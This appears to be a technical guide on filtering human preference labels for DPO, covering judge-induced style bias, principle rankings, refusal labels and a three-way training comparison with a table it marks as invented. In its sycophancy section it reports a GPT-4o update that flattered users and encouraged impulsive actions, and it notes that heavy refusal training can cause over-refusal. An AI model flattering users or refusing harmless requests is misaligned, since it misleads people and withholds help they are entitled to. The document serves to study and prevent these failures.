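DPO still can't satisfy both groups from the same prompt, because the loss treats their labels as contradictory. The prompt has to contain something that distinguishes the groups, such as a user's setting for lists or paragraphs. Otherwise the model learns the overall split, which at least leaves the minority's preferred answer fairly likely.

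### How a judge's taste gets into human labels

Accepting only the labels that an LLM judge agrees with can shift which style the accepted pairs favour, even though people supplied every label. Suppose each pair contains two equally good responses, one of which uses bullet points. Contributors choose the bulleted response 55% of the time, and the judge chooses it 70% of the time. If their choices are independent, both pick the bulleted response in 38.5% of pairs and both pick the plain one in 13.5%. A rule that requires agreement keeps those 52% of pairs, and the bulleted response is preferred in 74% of them.

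The accepted pairs favour bullet points more strongly than either the contributors or the judge did, because the filter multiplies the contributors' odds of choosing bullet points by the judge's. If contributors had no preference, bullet points would still win 70% of the accepted pairs. The effect is weaker when one response is clearly better, since most people and judges will choose it whatever its format.

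A preference label doesn't record which difference between the answers mattered. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas point out that two options usually differ in many ways at once, and that the standard Bradley–Terry model treats all these differences as equally plausible reasons for the choice. In Community Alignment, for example, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win, although 75% of contributors described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. A model trained on these pairs could still learn to avoid the subject where it is relevant.

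Wojtowicz and colleagues tried to reduce this ambiguity by showing people a few plain-language guesses about their reasons after each choice and letting them correct the guesses. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 people each, these corrections further improved predictions of people's later choices. The experiments trained preference models and didn't run DPO, but the result supports asking people to explain at least some of their choices.

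DPO experiments support the idea that uneven pairs can produce an uneven model. For example, Huang and Goyal's model adopted Gemma's emojis. A judge that consistently prefers one style should have a similar effect through the pairs it accepts, but win rates alone won't show this if they come from another judge with the same preference.

Model judges and people differ in how they prioritise principles, as well as in style. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) compared their priorities across 21 principles, such as being helpful and avoiding racism and sexism. GPT-4o first assessed which response in each pair followed each principle better. When two principles favoured different responses, the label showed which principle the annotator had prioritised. The researchers used these conflicts to rank the principles for each annotator, then counted how many pairs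 of principles a model ranked in the opposite order from people.

| Model | HH-RLHF (harmlessness) | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 reward model trained on the labels | 14% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53% | 16% |
| Llama-3 language model before RLHF | 69% | 51% |
| Llama-3 language model after RLHF | 71% | 52% |

The reward model trained on the labels was the closest to people's priorities on both datasets, which is one advantage of checking labels with the team's own reward model, although that model also learns the contributors' shared mistakes. The general-purpose judges are now several generations old, but their results varied enough between datasets that a team should test any judge on its own data.

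Buyl and colleagues take the last two rows as a sign that RLHF may fail to transfer people's priorities to the language model, even when the reward model has learned them. The test is weak evidence for that, because they had the language model compare two responses instead of examining what it wrote, and it may have been bad at comparing. Before RLHF, when all the applicable principles favoured the same response, Llama-3 chose the other one 66% of the time on HH-RLHF, which is worse than chance.

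People also went against such a consensus in 29% of cases on HH-RLHF and 14% on PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. Some may be mistakes, but others may reflect misreadings by GPT-4o, which had assessed the principles. GPT-4o's overall choices went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, so a team that used GPT-4o as a filter would discard most of these human labels without finding out whether the person or the model was right.

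An LLM judge also can't correct a preference it shares with contributors. Movva and colleagues found that headings, lists and bold text raised a response's chance of winning by 19 percentage points on LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots. Prior work cited in *Diverging Preferences* found that LLM judges also favour formatted answers. A filter that uses such a judge will accept pairs where the formatted answer won, so the team has to address formatting in its specification or balance it across pairs.

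### User approval and sycophancy

Users sometimes reward answers that please them over answers that are right. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT, that OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

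The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes the user ratings probably amplified the problem, because they can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

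OpenAI used reinforcement learning with several reward signals, not DPO. It doesn't report a version trained without the thumbs data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much those ratings contributed. OpenAI describes the explanation as an early assessment.

The case is still relevant to DPO because a preference for agreement could enter through ordinary pairs. Suppose a user writes, "My train leaves at 14:50 and takes 2 hours 35 minutes, so I'll arrive at 17:15, right?" One response agrees, and the other explains that the train arrives at 17:25. A user who trusts their own arithmetic may read both carefully and still choose the first, so attention checks won't help. If DPO on user-approved pairs is the last stage of training, there is also no separate reward signal to counteract the preference.

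It makes more sense to check whether the user's claim is true than to reject every pair in which the chosen response agrees with the user. Users are often right, and Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend found that judges can miss mistakes that users correctly point out. The first pairs to check are those in which one response accepts the claim and the other disputes it. For advice without a verifiable answer, the team could ask a sample of users again a few days later, when they know how the advice turned out.

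How much people reward agreeable answers also depends on whom the team asks. In the analysis by Movva and colleagues, an optimistic answer that left out criticism was 12 points more likely to win in Community Alignment, while Reddit users tended to favour a critical stance. On HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question made a response 14 points less likely to win. These traits aren't the same as sycophancy, and the figures are correlations in the labels, not changes in a trained model. Still, the figures suggest that pooling datasets can cancel out some preferences and reinforce others in ways that are hard to predict.

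### Refusals and harmful answers

On LMArena, a response that refused the user's request was 31 percentage points less likely to win, the largest effect Movva and colleagues found in that dataset. They read the pairs in which this feature was strongest and found that the refusals were correct and the other response was often unsafe. Many of these users had presumably asked for something harmful and chosen the response that provided it, so they weren't necessarily careless, and a reliability score would have no basis for flagging them.

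The researchers flipped the labels on up to 1,000 of the pairs with the strongest version of this feature and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the modified data. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on the other parts, which include mathematics and following instructions, didn't change measurably. The source data had about 240,000 comparisons before filtering, so a small share of the labels seems to have caused most of the poor safety accuracy.

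*SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for reward models. Changing a small part of a safety dataset made a reward model safer or less safe, depending on the change, without making it worse at general chat. Neither result shows what a DPO model would do, but the effect should be in the same direction because DPO learns from the same labels through a similar loss.

Removing suspect pairs usually works better than flipping their labels in general data cleaning, but this intervention flipped only a narrow group of pairs whose correct label a team could decide from its own policy. Removing those pairs would stop them from teaching the model to avoid refusals, but wouldn't give it examples in which a refusal is the preferred response. The team should also test harmless requests after flipping labels, because a model trained on many preferred refusals may start to refuse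 too much.

An LLM judge can push the model in the opposite direction. *Diverging Preferences* looked at disputed pairs in which one response complied with a request and the other refused. The judge picked the complying response 68% of the time, picked the refusal 18% of the time, and called the rest ties. If contributors were evenly split and chose independently of the judge, compliance would win in 79% of the pairs that an agreement filter accepted.

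The judge also affected which kind of refusal won. Refusals that encouraged the user to seek professional help beat other refusals in 77% of comparisons, while those that plainly stated an inability to comply won 22%. A team that wants short, plain refusals would need to ask for them in the judge's instructions.

Some teams add a safety rule. *Llama 2* (2023) describes leaving out every pair in which the chosen response was unsafe and the other was safe. Its developers expected people to prefer safer responses anyway, but at least some LMArena voters did not. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (2024) filtered a safety dataset of 297,000 pairs, keeping only those with both a preference label and a designated safe answer. About 105,000 pairs, or 35%, remained for training and testing. A rule this strict can change the mix of topics as well as the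 safety of the labels.

Pairs with two unsafe responses are harder to judge. About one in ten of the HH-RLHF pairs that Yeh, Wang and colleagues relabelled had two harmful responses. Suppose a model gives two such responses a probability of 0.30 each and refuses with probability 0.40. The table shows two possible results of training on the pair.

| Response | Before DPO | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|---|
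| Chosen (harmful) | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Rejected (more harmful) | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Refusal | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

In both models, the chosen response ends up seven times as likely as the rejected one, so the DPO loss is the same (0.601 at β = 0.1), even though one model refuses three times as often as the other. The outcome in practice will depend on the other pairs and on how the model generalises. Likelihood displacement makes it even less predictable.

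Dropping pairs in which both responses are unsafe is the safer default. It matters most if the team also fine-tunes on the chosen responses, since the model would then copy a harmful answer directly. If a dangerous subject has few other pairs, the team should write a safe response and pair it with one of the unsafe ones, so that the training data includes a comparison between safe and unsafe answers on that subject.

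### A three-way training comparison

A team can measure these effects by training three models from the same starting point, with the same settings:

1. one on the pairs that the rule accepts;
2. one on a random subset of the same size;
3. one on all the pairs.

Comparing the model trained on accepted pairs with the one trained on the random subset shows the effect of which pairs the rule accepts. The effect of having less data is the difference between the random-subset model and the one trained on all pairs. Training on all pairs takes more steps per pass, so the team should save a version of that model after the same number of steps as the other two. The team should also repeat each run with several random seeds, drawing a new random subset each time.

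The test prompts must come from the unfiltered data, because applying the acceptance rule to the test set will remove the questions on which the models may differ. The judge or reward model that the rule uses shouldn't score the results either.

| Measure | Test |
|---|---|
| Length and style | Median number of words, and the share of answers with lists or headings, on the same prompts |
| Agreement with users' mistakes | The same questions asked neutrally and with a false claim from the user, plus some in which the user correctly disputes an answer |
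| Refusals | Harmful requests and harmless ones with similar wording, reported separately |
| Factual accuracy | Questions with known answers, counting wrong answers and admissions of ignorance separately |
| Results by group | People from each group compare each model's answers with those of the model before DPO |

The questions in which the user is right test whether the model has merely become stubborn. For the last measure, the team should recruit similar numbers of people from each group. With 400 comparisons per group, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points for one win rate and 7 for the difference between two. If a group supplies only 40 comparisons, the margin on its win rate grows to about 15 points, and the team could miss a serious loss.

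These invented results show how to read the comparison:

| Measure | All pairs | Random subset | Accepted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median answer length | 210 words | 205 words | 290 words |
| Accepts a user's false claim | 18% | 19% | 18% |
| Refuses harmful requests | 85% | 74% | 75% |
| Win rate with the majority group | 60% | 58% | 65% |
| Win rate with the minority group | 57% | 56% | 48% |

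The longer answers come from the acceptance rule, because training on the random subset didn't produce them. The drop in refusals comes from having fewer pairs, so the team should add safety data instead of changing the threshold. The rule has no visible effect on whether the model agrees with users' mistakes.

A team that checks only the average win rate could miss the harm to the minority. The minority's win rate is 8 points lower with the accepted pairs than with the random subset, and this group now slightly prefers the model from before DPO. If the majority makes up 70% of users, the average still rises from 57.4% to 59.9%. The team could restore the disputed pairs at reduced weight, or apply the agreement threshold within each group, and then repeat the comparison.

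The team should decide before training how large a loss it will accept on each measure, since a good average makes a bad result elsewhere easier to excuse. A few people should also read answers from all three models without knowing which is which. Some of the expert testers of OpenAI's GPT-4o update felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched the update because test results and early users' reactions were positive. If these readers notice a problem that none of the measures covers, the team should write a test for it before adopting the rule.
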